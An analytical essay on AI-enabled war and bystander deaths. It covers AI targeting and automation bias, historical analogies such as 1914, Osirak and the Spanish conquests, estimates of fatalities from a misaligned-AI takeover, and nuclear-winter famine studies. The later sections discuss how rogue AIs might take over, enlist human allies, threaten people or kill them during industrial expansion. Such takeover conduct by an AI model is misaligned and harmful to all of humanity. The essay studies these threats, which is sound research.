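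A human reviewer is the usual safeguard, but Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. People tend to defer to a machine even when their job is to correct it, which psychologists call automation bias. Crootof blames this bias for the deaths of 290 people in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In Crootof's account, the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter, and the crew believed the label despite contradictory data. O'Connor instead describes the shootdown as human error by an overwhelmed crew. Both explanations could be right, since a crew with no time to think is more likely to trust its screen.

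The technology doesn't determine how long a military spends reviewing targets, however. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours, which 125 people could do in one eight-hour shift. A large military can spare that many people, particularly when it chooses the date of the attack. But the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who specialise in protecting civilians. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that officials have kept the remaining staff from investigating Minab.

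The legal duty to verify targets depends on what is "feasible" with the tools and time available, so AI that can quickly compare images or search the web ought to raise the standard. A commander who had AI to assemble a strike in minutes could presumably also have used it to look up the address. However, Crootof points out that criminal liability requires wilful conduct, so people who cause deaths by mistake usually face no penalty, and the victims' families have no right to compensation.

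Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that an army can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the results. After Minab, the military did not order the standard third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts study all the available intelligence on a strike. Cohen's sources say that Central Command also restricted access to interviews that might have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake while the bombing went on. Another official defended skipping the third stage, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

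The standards that slipped in Iran would probably slip further in a war between great powers, even if people still approved every strike and the machine-speed escalation that Brundage fears never happened. The United States chose when to attack Iran and had years to check a fixed building. Against an opponent that could destroy its aircraft and satellites within hours, it would have far more targets to strike and a much better excuse for hurrying.

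Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a human. This would take few resources and might well have identified the school. But the Pentagon's software already showed a warning that its intelligence was old, and commanders went ahead. Another warning would help only if the system blocked a target until somebody had checked it again. Militaries would surely want a way to override the block, and commanders in a hurry would be the most likely to use it.

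## Historical comparisons and where they fail

The Iran war set a superpower against a much weaker country. For wars between equals, or against something stronger than people, writers on AI turn to older history. They cite July 1914, America's nuclear monopoly and the bombing of nuclear reactors when they discuss how a war over AI might start, and the Reformation, nuclear fallout and the Spanish conquests when they discuss whom it would hurt.

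### The trains of July 1914

In 2023, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger said the United States and China were in a "classic pre-World War I situation", in which neither could concede much and any disturbance might be catastrophic (Bove, *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China...*, 2023). Country Squire's *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II* (2023) compares the dangers of AI to European armies' dependence on trains.

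In the argument about trains, Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France before Russia was ready. Its plan would fail if the others got a head start, so every country had a reason to mobilise first. The rail movements were rigid and hard to reverse, and each country's mobilisation forced the next country to mobilise. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, recalls the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that the timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. In the AI version of the argument, automated forces take the place of the trains.

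Historians have since challenged this account, as Gavin explains in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. Austria-Hungary debated for more than three weeks before it sent Serbia an ultimatum. Europe had also come through dangerous crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912 without a general war, although the railways already existed. The railway schedules were also less rigid than the generals said. On 1 August the Kaiser wrongly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff to send the whole army east. The chief of staff said this was impossible, but the general who had run the military railways later published a book to show that it could have been done. Gavin concludes that political rivalries caused the war, and that railways at most made leaders more willing to gamble.

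The comparison works better as an example of a closing window. France and Russia were planning more and better railways, so German leaders expected to lose their advantage within a few years. The idea that such shifts cause wars goes back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, as Rendall and colleagues note. But Germany could watch its rivals lay track. Gavin, comparing railways with cyber weapons, points out that nobody can hide a railway or quickly reroute it, whereas software is easy to hide and change. AI is somewhere in between, because a satellite can find a data centre but not the model inside it. A government could therefore go to war because it wrongly believed it was about to lose its advantage.

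Speed is another difference. Diplomats had five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and Britain's entry into the war, and they still failed to prevent a general war. If automated forces left diplomats only minutes, a comparison with 1914 would understate the risk of war.

A country that mobilised late in 1914 could lose the war, but a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states are less likely to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed when they are more confident in their second-strike forces. If so, the comparison with 1914 applies better to countries with small or exposed arsenals than to the United States. Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet, because armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear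 systems.

Gavin notes that Europe had few institutions for managing a crisis in 1914. Enemies had nowhere to negotiate, and even allies hid their plans from each other. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that countries could share information about military systems that use machine learning. It would be most useful after an accident, such as a faulty drone firing on a ship, provided the other side paused long enough to ask what had happened.

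Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* draws a different lesson from the same railways. German leaders believed that railways and a strong arms industry had given them a formula for rapid conquest, and about ten million people died in the four years that followed. The commentary warns that a partial lead in AI could inspire the same confidence, and finds similar mistakes in Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, America's of Iraq and Russia's of Ukraine. It concedes that quick victories do happen. Gavin notes that Prussia used railways to win surprisingly fast wars between 1864 and 1871. Its rivals then built railways of their own. A country that uses AI to beat a weak opponent easily could become similarly overconfident about a war with an equal.

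Germany's plan for a quick victory also endangered civilians in neutral Belgium, because the army's fastest route into France ran through it. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer count about 6,400 civilians whom German troops deliberately killed in Belgium and France in 1914. In a war over AI, the neutral countries at similar risk might be those that make the chips or host the data centres.

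### Small wars that grow

The First World War began as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out that the worst great-power wars of the twentieth century grew out of or alongside smaller conflicts. They think smaller conflicts get too little attention in research on AI and war.

Their model of escalation multiplies four numbers: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers take opposite sides in them, how often that leads to a confrontation, and how often leaders fail to defuse it. Suppose 50 small wars start in a decade, great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 10% of those produce a confrontation, and leaders defuse 98% of confrontations. The expected number of great-power wars is then

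50 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.01,

or about a 1% risk. If leaders defuse only 96% of confrontations, the risk doubles, although they still succeed almost every time.

The Cold War had many proxy wars but no direct war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues think this was because leaders managed the risk, sometimes only barely, rather than because the risk was low. Leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and could hold back the allies they were arming. AI could weaken all of these safeguards, for example if a small country's autonomous drones attacked before its patron could object. But AI might also help leaders verify what had happened, and Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the size of the overall effect.

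### America's nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses those years to ask what a country or an AI would do with a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage or been able to get one. It could have threatened to bomb any country that tried to build nuclear weapons, or offered to hand its own weapons to a strong world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for the threat. The United States made a version of the offer in 1946, the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

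Winter-Levy points out that the United States never used this monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but this offers limited reassurance because historians have found that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. David Alan Rosenberg showed that the United States had parts for only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. A preventive war would therefore have endangered many people in countries friendly to the United States, as well as Soviet civilians.

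American officials also thought they had more time. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate that didn't yet take account of it gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A leader who expects a monopoly to last for years has little reason to start a war right away, but today's leading AI companies have a lead of around three months and can't count on having that much time.

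Restraint may also have depended on having human leaders. Bostrom observes that a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of getting ten times as much, even though the expected amount of territory is the same. An AI that only wanted to maximise its expected resources would be indifferent to the gamble. But the American government had moral as well as practical objections to preventive war, and an AI trained on human values might share them. The years of American nuclear monopoly are therefore some evidence about how a government with superintelligence would behave, but very little about how a misaligned AI would.

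Kreps, writing with colleagues, looks at a longer period, from 1945 to 1962. She argues that the superpowers' doubts about each other led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and she thinks secrecy about AI could have the same effect. But better information wouldn't have settled everything. The two sides would still have wanted different things for Berlin and Korea even if each had known exactly how many bombs the other had.

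### Bombing a rival's reactor

Mueller, in the same collection, notes that nearly all the ways of attacking an AI project resemble attacks that governments have carried out or considered against nuclear programmes. The best-known case is Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said it had struck before the reactor was running so that radiation wouldn't reach the people of Baghdad.

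In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route to the bomb but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 staff to 7,000 after the raid. Some of Hamza's other claims about Iraqi weapons turned out to be wrong, so these figures may be too high. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, when war and then inspectors ended the programme, but by Braut-Hegghammer's account it was close to building one.

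Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb that October. That decision is probably the closest precedent for a great power worried about another's AI, except that China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, as it can now.

An attack on an AI programme would probably spur it less than the Osirak strike spurred Iraq's nuclear programme. The United States and China already spend enormous sums on AI, and neither could easily expand its effort seventeenfold, as Iraq did. But the country attacked could still move the work underground, away from inspectors, and cut back on safety research. The attacker would then know less about a more determined rival, which was the worst effect of the Osirak strike.

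Delaying a rival also brings a greater advantage in an AI race. A country that set back a rival's AI by six months could use the time to pull ahead, whereas setting Iraq back by five years did not make Israel's own weapons more powerful. This makes sabotage more tempting than the nuclear record suggests, provided the attack would work. Sabotaging AI may be harder than bombing Osirak, which was a single building, because AI systems can be kept at several sites and restored from backups.

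### Well-meaning enemies and neutral neighbours

The comparisons so far involve governments that fear each other's power. Turchin and Denkenberger use the Reformation as an example of a war between sides that both mean well. One AI might care only about people, while another cared about every living thing. Or one might insist that people make their own choices, while another wanted to build a paradise for them whether they asked for it or not. They think humans would probably be fine under either AI in the first pair, so a war between those two could kill people over a choice between futures that most people would accept.

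The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) shows how bad such a war could be. Historians' estimates of the fall in the Holy Roman Empire's population range from about 15% to 35%. Hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did, because armies fed themselves from the land they crossed and carried infections with them.

The Thirty Years' War is a poor example of a war between people who disagreed only about what was good. The historian Peter Wilson argues that it wasn't primarily a religious war. Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, and later entered the war itself. Religious differences had been just as deep in 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territories and gave subjects who disagreed a right to leave. That settlement prevented a general war in the Holy Roman Empire for about sixty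 years. Two benevolent AIs could try something similar and let people choose which of them to live under.

The comparison is partly right, because in both cases very high stakes can make terrible harm seem acceptable. A ruler who believed that heresy sent souls to hell could justify almost any war against it. Suppose an AI expects a trillion people to live in the future and thinks its own plan would make their lives 1% better than its rival's would. If it simply adds up the gains, winning is worth 10 billion good lives, more than the number of people alive today. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a benevolent AI could even threaten humanity with extinction if it thought the value of winning outweighed the risk. To prevent this, developers would have to give an AI a rule against sacrificing people that it would follow however large the expected benefit.

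Turchin and Denkenberger draw a comparison with nuclear war, in which fallout and nuclear winter could reach neutral countries. No two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so the evidence on fallout comes mostly from tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away and a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September.

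The islanders and the crew were bystanders. The people who ran the test had tried to keep others out of the way, but they misjudged the size of the explosion. An AI could make the same kind of mistake with a weapon it had never tested.

Fallout weakens over time. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as after one hour. A weapon that copies itself can instead grow stronger. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a computer virus with some AI abilities that a state builds to wreck an enemy's infrastructure and that later spreads around the world by accident. Most people were protected from the Bikini test by their distance from it, but distance would do little to protect them from such a virus.

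### The Spanish conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world without being far ahead of it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they weren't united, since Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo, who stresses that he isn't a historian, concludes that it is less implausible than people think for a small AI to take over the world if conditions are mildly favourable.

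The local wars matter most for a multipolar takeoff. Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two Inca brothers. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) attributes much of the Spanish success to such divisions and to epidemics. An AI could likewise offer to help whichever country was losing, as Agent-4 does in Veld's story.

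Tlaxcala did comparatively well out of its alliance with the Spanish, keeping its own council and some privileges under Spanish rule for centuries. But smallpox killed Tlaxcalans too. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 range from about 5 million to 25 million, and by the early 1600s only one or two million indigenous people were left.

The comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weakest on the epidemics. The Spaniards didn't plan them and were largely immune to them. An AI wouldn't get such help by luck, though it can't catch a disease and might be able to design one. The Aztecs also had never heard of Spain before the ships came. In a slow takeoff, people would have years to study the AIs they were building, and could agree in advance not to accept an AI's help against each other. It is less certain that they would keep that agreement while losing a war.

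### Whether the victor would need the survivors

Most of these conquerors and armies had a reason to stop killing, because they wanted something from the people they defeated. The Spanish crown granted colonists the labour and tribute of whole communities, and a prince who won a province in the Thirty Years' War wanted peasants left there to tax.

Being useful was never a reliable protection. On Hispaniola, the first large Spanish colony in the Americas, colonists wanted the Taíno people to mine gold, but overwork, violence and disease killed most of them. A count in 1514 found only about 26,000. The colonists then brought in growing numbers of enslaved Africans. Being useful didn't save the Taíno, because the colonists could replace them. An AI could replace workers far more cheaply, by copying software and building robots.

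At first, an AI would need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than four million industrial robots in factories in 2024, but most do a narrow job in one place and rely on people to repair them. If an AI killed everyone too early, its machines might wear out before it could make more. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a young AI could need human labour, but they expect this period to be short and think a few enslaved people might be enough. They also say an AI would have various reasons to keep humans alive, so it is less likely to kill them for raw materials than earlier writers supposed. Preserving people's whole way of life would take more resources than keeping them alive.

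A slow takeoff would probably lengthen the period of dependence, and it could also weaken the position of people on the winning side. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes how industrialisation let governments mobilise entire societies for total war, which killed tens of millions of people. Those governments needed millions of willing soldiers and factory workers, so they had to keep them fed and reasonably loyal. A government with robot soldiers and automated factories would have much less reason to care whether its own citizens survived a war.

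Moral objections, as well as the usefulness of the conquered, restrained past victors. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas and others persuaded the Spanish crown to pass laws in 1542 that banned the enslavement of indigenous people and limited what colonists could demand from them. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the crown withdrew some of the laws. Still, some of the conquerors defended the conquered, and their shared religion taught that the people they ruled had souls. Misaligned AIs might not disagree among themselves about how to treat humans.

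People would have the most bargaining power while AIs still needed them. They could use it to demand protection for later, when their work no longer mattered. But an AI that agreed would face an extreme form of the commitment problem, because by then people could neither offer it anything nor punish it for breaking its promise.

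## How many bystanders might die, and from what

An AI that no longer needed people might still leave many of them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they separate the causes of death, so readers can see which ones a war between AIs would make worse.

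All of these figures assume that a takeover has already happened, so they leave out deaths in wars that end without one.

### If AI takes over

Greenblatt gets the total by adding two groups of outcomes. Everyone dies in 25% of cases, and about 35% of people die in the other 75%:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

Greenblatt counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. His definition of death also includes altering someone's mind so drastically, without their consent, that little of the original person remains.

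| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **The takeover itself** | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |
| **Industrial expansion** | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| **A wish to kill or alter people** | 4% | 8% chance of killing many people |

The takeover figures assume that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. If the causes are independent, the three extinction risks combine to about 23%, close to Greenblatt's 25%. In cases without extinction, about 21% of people die from the takeover, about 16% from industrial expansion, and perhaps 3% from deliberate killing. Allowing for overlap, the total is about 36%, which roughly matches the 35% figure.

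AIs with all the power might kill people as a by-product of industrial expansion, by building so fast that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Slowing down enough to keep people alive would probably delay them by less than a month. For AIs that plan to use the resources of other galaxies for billions of years, Greenblatt puts the loss at well below a billionth of what they could eventually reach. So an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, though perhaps only in a shelter on a ruined planet.

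Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have some small motive of this kind. They might care a little themselves, or expect somebody else, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for sparing people. If they have such a motive, there is about a 15% chance that it isn't enough, so people have about a 72% chance of being spared (0.85 × 0.85). That leaves a 28% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, which Greenblatt lowers to about 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

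The 85% matters more than any other number here. One commenter on the notes would go no higher than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15%, and keeping everything else the same, raises the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity to nearly 90%. Nobody has a good way to settle this disagreement, because it is about the motives of AIs that don't exist yet.

### Why rivalry makes it worse

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a higher share of people, because they would be less confident of winning without doing so. An AI that had won most of the power but not all of it might also exterminate people to protect its position. Failed takeover attempts could kill many more. Having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from something like a pandemic. A slow takeoff would probably mean more years in which AIs are strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak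 to win easily.

Safety measures could therefore save many lives by stopping some early takeover attempts, even if a later one succeeded. An AI might also hold back because it needed human allies for a while. That would protect its allies, but not necessarily people on a rival's side.

An industrial race could be even more dangerous. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry, and industry doubles every month. If one AI stops growing for a month to keep the planet habitable, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third. An AI with no rival would lose less than a billionth of its future resources by pausing for the same month. An AI that cared slightly about people could easily accept the smaller loss, but not the larger one.

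If both AIs paused for the month, each would keep its half. Greenblatt therefore expects a race to kill people only if the AIs can't coordinate and sparing people would put an AI at a significant disadvantage. A treaty could save humanity with almost no loss to either AI, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped building.

Paul Christiano gives this kind of rivalry even more weight. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die is that powerful AIs at war with each other have to develop quickly or seize resources from people to win. He thinks the next most likely reason is that weak AIs might carry out threats to make humans back down. This resembles the hostage-taking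 that Turchin and Denkenberger describe, except that the AIs would threaten the same people they want to give in.

Soares replies that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. So they disagree partly about takeoff. If several AIs stay close together for years, as they might in a slow takeoff, Christiano's main reason for expecting mass death becomes more plausible. If one AI pulls far ahead, it can spare people with little risk to itself, and their survival depends on whether its goals give it a reason to.

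Soares's essay gives another reason why even an AI without rivals might kill everyone. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, and killing them might be easier than watching them all. A commenter answers that assigning several superintelligent AI guards to every person would still use only a tiny fraction of such an AI's resources. That seems right for an AI that has already won. An AI at war would have better uses for billions of guards, and more reason to fear that people would help its enemy.

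The estimates in this discussion have also changed a lot. A commenter called Ryan, apparently Greenblatt, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. This is a sensible response to new arguments, but it also shows that the estimates rest on little evidence.

### Losing the protection of the law

Matthew Barnett's case for trade over war also implies that AIs would have little reason to kill people in peacetime. AIs could defeat people so easily that people would be no threat to them. Barnett expects people to live on legally protected investments and pensions.

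Another participant in the same discussion agreed that AIs would have no strong reason to go out of their way to kill people who didn't resist. But the participant could imagine a lot of collateral damage if AIs fought each other over resources, and Barnett shared that worry.

A war would remove much of what protects people in Barnett's account. An AI fighting for its existence is unlikely to spare a power station just because a pension fund owns it. A critic of Barnett's argument pointed out that the raw materials in cities might eventually be worth much more than human labour. During a war, an AI might need whatever materials it could reach within days, whereas in peacetime it could wait for metal from a mine.

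So Barnett's optimism about peace between people and AIs is compatible with a very high death toll if the AIs fight each other.

### Stories in which almost nobody survives

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether the killer was a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or an AI. An attack on a few people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional, so under this taxonomy the deaths of bystanders in such a war belong with deliberate mass murder, even though nobody wanted those particular people dead.

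Three of the five stories involve a war. In the first, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose by fighting. They defend their borders with millions of drones and program them to respond automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. The responses are too strong, and each one crosses another line. Leaders who want to stop look weak, and people die as the machines keep fighting.

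This is a flash war that never ends. The start is plausible, but the story doesn't explain why drones built to defend borders would kill almost everyone, even in countries far from any fighting. The drones would need fuel, spare parts and orders that covered the whole world.

The second war is between robotics companies and governments. A company destroys a foreign country's spy drones and then attacks that country without permission. The company's own government uses force against it, which frightens other robotics companies, and civil wars break out in many countries. One company has secretly made a lethal pathogen and a vaccine for its staff. When it becomes desperate, it releases the pathogen everywhere and offers the vaccine in return for its safety. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

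The company's plan is reckless, but the story explains how a fairly small combatant could kill people all over the world. The pathogen spreads by itself, so the company doesn't need enough drones to reach everyone. Vaccines and other medical defences would protect bystanders from this war better than any limit on the number of drones.

In the third story, two AIs seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of people accept them as a new government, and a world war between their supporters and opponents kills a large portion of humanity. The AIs' side wins, and the survivors lead pleasant lives while the AIs build an economy that doesn't need people. Eventually the AIs harvest the biosphere for materials and fuel, killing everyone left, including their own supporters. In Greenblatt's terms, many people die in the takeover and industrial expansion kills the rest.

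Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. They wrote the stories for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and describing a possible route is enough to answer them. But a government can't tell from the stories which route to worry about most.

### Famine in countries that didn't fight

Scientists have studied the danger of nuclear winter to bystanders in much more detail, because it needs no new technology. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If the fires are intense enough, they send soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail in the cold, exporting countries keep their food, and people starve thousands of miles from the war.

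Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports on a 2022 study led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Xia's team combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would be without food by the end of the second year after a nuclear war.

| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
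| **India and Pakistan** (small weapons) | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| **India and Pakistan** (larger weapons) | 250 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| **India and Pakistan** (larger weapons) | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| **United States and Russia**, with attacks on five other countries | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of them live in countries that took no part in the war. In the second row, available food falls by about 5% in India and 12% in Pakistan, but by 60% in the United States, 75% in China and 88% in Russia. Crops in the north already grow close to the lowest temperatures they can stand, so sudden cooling does more damage there.

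The last row assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Those seven countries had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year of the study's population figures. Even if all of them starved, at least 3.2 billion of the people without food would be in countries that were not attacked.

These numbers depend heavily on what people do after the war. Xia's team assumed that international trade in food stops completely, and that each country then gives as many of its people as possible 1,911 calories a day and the rest nothing. These assumptions are pessimistic about cooperation between countries but optimistic about fairness within them. Under them, a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. In another version, there is enough food for everybody after the same war, because countries share all food equally, waste none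 of it at home and eat all the grain they would have fed to animals.

Sharing food would not be enough after the largest war, because the food supply would fall by more than 70%. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and factories could make food from wood or gas, but the study leaves out these measures because they would be hard to carry out by the second year. It also leaves out factors that would worsen the famine, such as radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. If the war also destroyed power grids and communications, as in Zweibelson's story, even generous countries would struggle to send food abroad.

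Researchers at Penn State University have since simulated maize harvests with a different crop model. According to PreventionWeb, one of them warned that even a 7% fall in world crop production would probably increase hunger, while an 80% fall would be catastrophic. Using a second crop model helps check how plants respond to cold and darkness, but it doesn't test whether the soot would reach the stratosphere.

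### How much soot would there be?

The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, contrasts Xia's results with those of Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise that high.

Critics mainly object that the Los Alamos team simulated the wrong kind of city. *Nuclear Famine* (Bivens, 2022), a report for a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes the target as a suburb of Atlanta with a golf course and large gardens. Other scientists calculated that Indian and Pakistani cities contain at least ten times as much flammable material. The simulated fire also lasted only 40 minutes, whereas large city fires in the Second World War burned for hours or days. The team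 conceded that its choice of weather and other conditions prevented a firestorm, in which a huge fire draws in winds of hurricane strength.

Recent forest fires have settled part of the argument by showing that soot can reach the stratosphere and stay there for months. The Los Alamos team had cited forest fires as evidence that this would rarely happen. In 2017, smoke from Canadian fires rose to 12 kilometres, and over the next two months the sun warmed the soot and lifted it to 23 kilometres. Smoke from Australian fires in 2019 and 2020 also stayed in the stratosphere for months.

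The fires confirm that sunlight can lift soot and keep it aloft, but they are weak evidence of how much soot a war would send up. They put at most about 20,000 tonnes into the stratosphere, while the smallest war in the table produces 250 times as much. Bivens also reports that researchers who looked for cooling after the city fires of the Second World War got inconclusive results.

At the request of Congress, a committee of scientists reviewed the research for the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee had access to classified work on the fires but did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and what they would emit, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. For example, modern buildings contain different materials from those of 1945, and nobody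 knows how well rubble burns.

The committee proposed four wars for future studies, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them, though some earlier studies had assumed they would use all. The largest war in Xia's study uses 4,400 warheads, more than twice the committee's largest. But soot doesn't fall in proportion to the number of weapons. In the table, 250 weapons produce only about a fifth less soot than 500. The amount of soot also depends heavily on the targets, because there is little to burn in a desert.

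Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, which would have an advantage they didn't design for. If a war over AI became nuclear, strikes on remote data centres would produce much less soot than strikes on data centres in suburbs. The advantage would disappear if either side went on to attack cities.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the committee largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. Most researchers agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly don't. Ross suspects that institutional interests play a part, because a nuclear first strike is harder to defend as policy if the resulting climate disaster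 would also hit the attacker. Even if they do, that doesn't show which side is right about the fires. It would help more if the weapons laboratories shared their models and if, as the committee recommends, several teams simulated the same war. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

Until then, Xia's estimate of billions of deaths is best read as what could happen if the fires are large and countries stop sharing food, not as a central forecast for any nuclear war. A country that plans to stay neutral still has good reason to store food and agree in advance on who will keep exporting, because its own people could starve.

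### The odds of a great-power war

The famine estimates assume that a war has already begun. *Great power war*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Most such wars would not be nuclear or kill billions.

According to the guide, there have been about two great-power wars a century for the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. If that rate still held, there would be an 80% chance of at least one in the next 80 years. But the same rate gives only a 20% chance of the 80 years without one since 1945, which is some evidence that the danger has fallen. An adjusted calculation gives a 22% chance of a great-power war by 2050 and 45% by 2100. In March 2023, more than three years ago, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20% chance of a third world war with more than ten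 million deaths before 2050.

80,000 Hours also estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's future. The range is wide because the guide uses two very different methods to estimate the risk.

One method is to extrapolate from past wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to wars since 1816, in which most are small but a few are enormous. It implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a risk of about 1.5%. According to the guide, this is too high, because it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. But Braumoeller's data cover only deaths in battle, so they leave out deaths from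 famines and epidemics, which kill most bystanders.

The other method adds up guesses about the risk from each kind of weapon. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at 0.01% over the next century and attributes half of that, 0.005%, to major wars. It assumes another 0.005% each for biological weapons, AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional war. The total is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

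The guide estimates from these results that the chance of extinction through war is 0.025% to 1%. It doubles this to allow for wars that people survive but that do permanent damage, for instance by leaving a dictatorship in charge of the world. The doubling is a guess, and so is the 0.005% for AI, which is no higher than the figure for conventional war. Anyone persuaded by Christiano's argument about warring AIs should probably use a much higher figure.

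Existential risk is also a poor measure of the danger to bystanders, since a war that killed two billion people might not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. *Extinction of the human species* finds nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, a finding consistent with every famine in Xia's table. 80,000 Hours guesses that a war killing 800 million people is about three times as likely as one killing eight billion.

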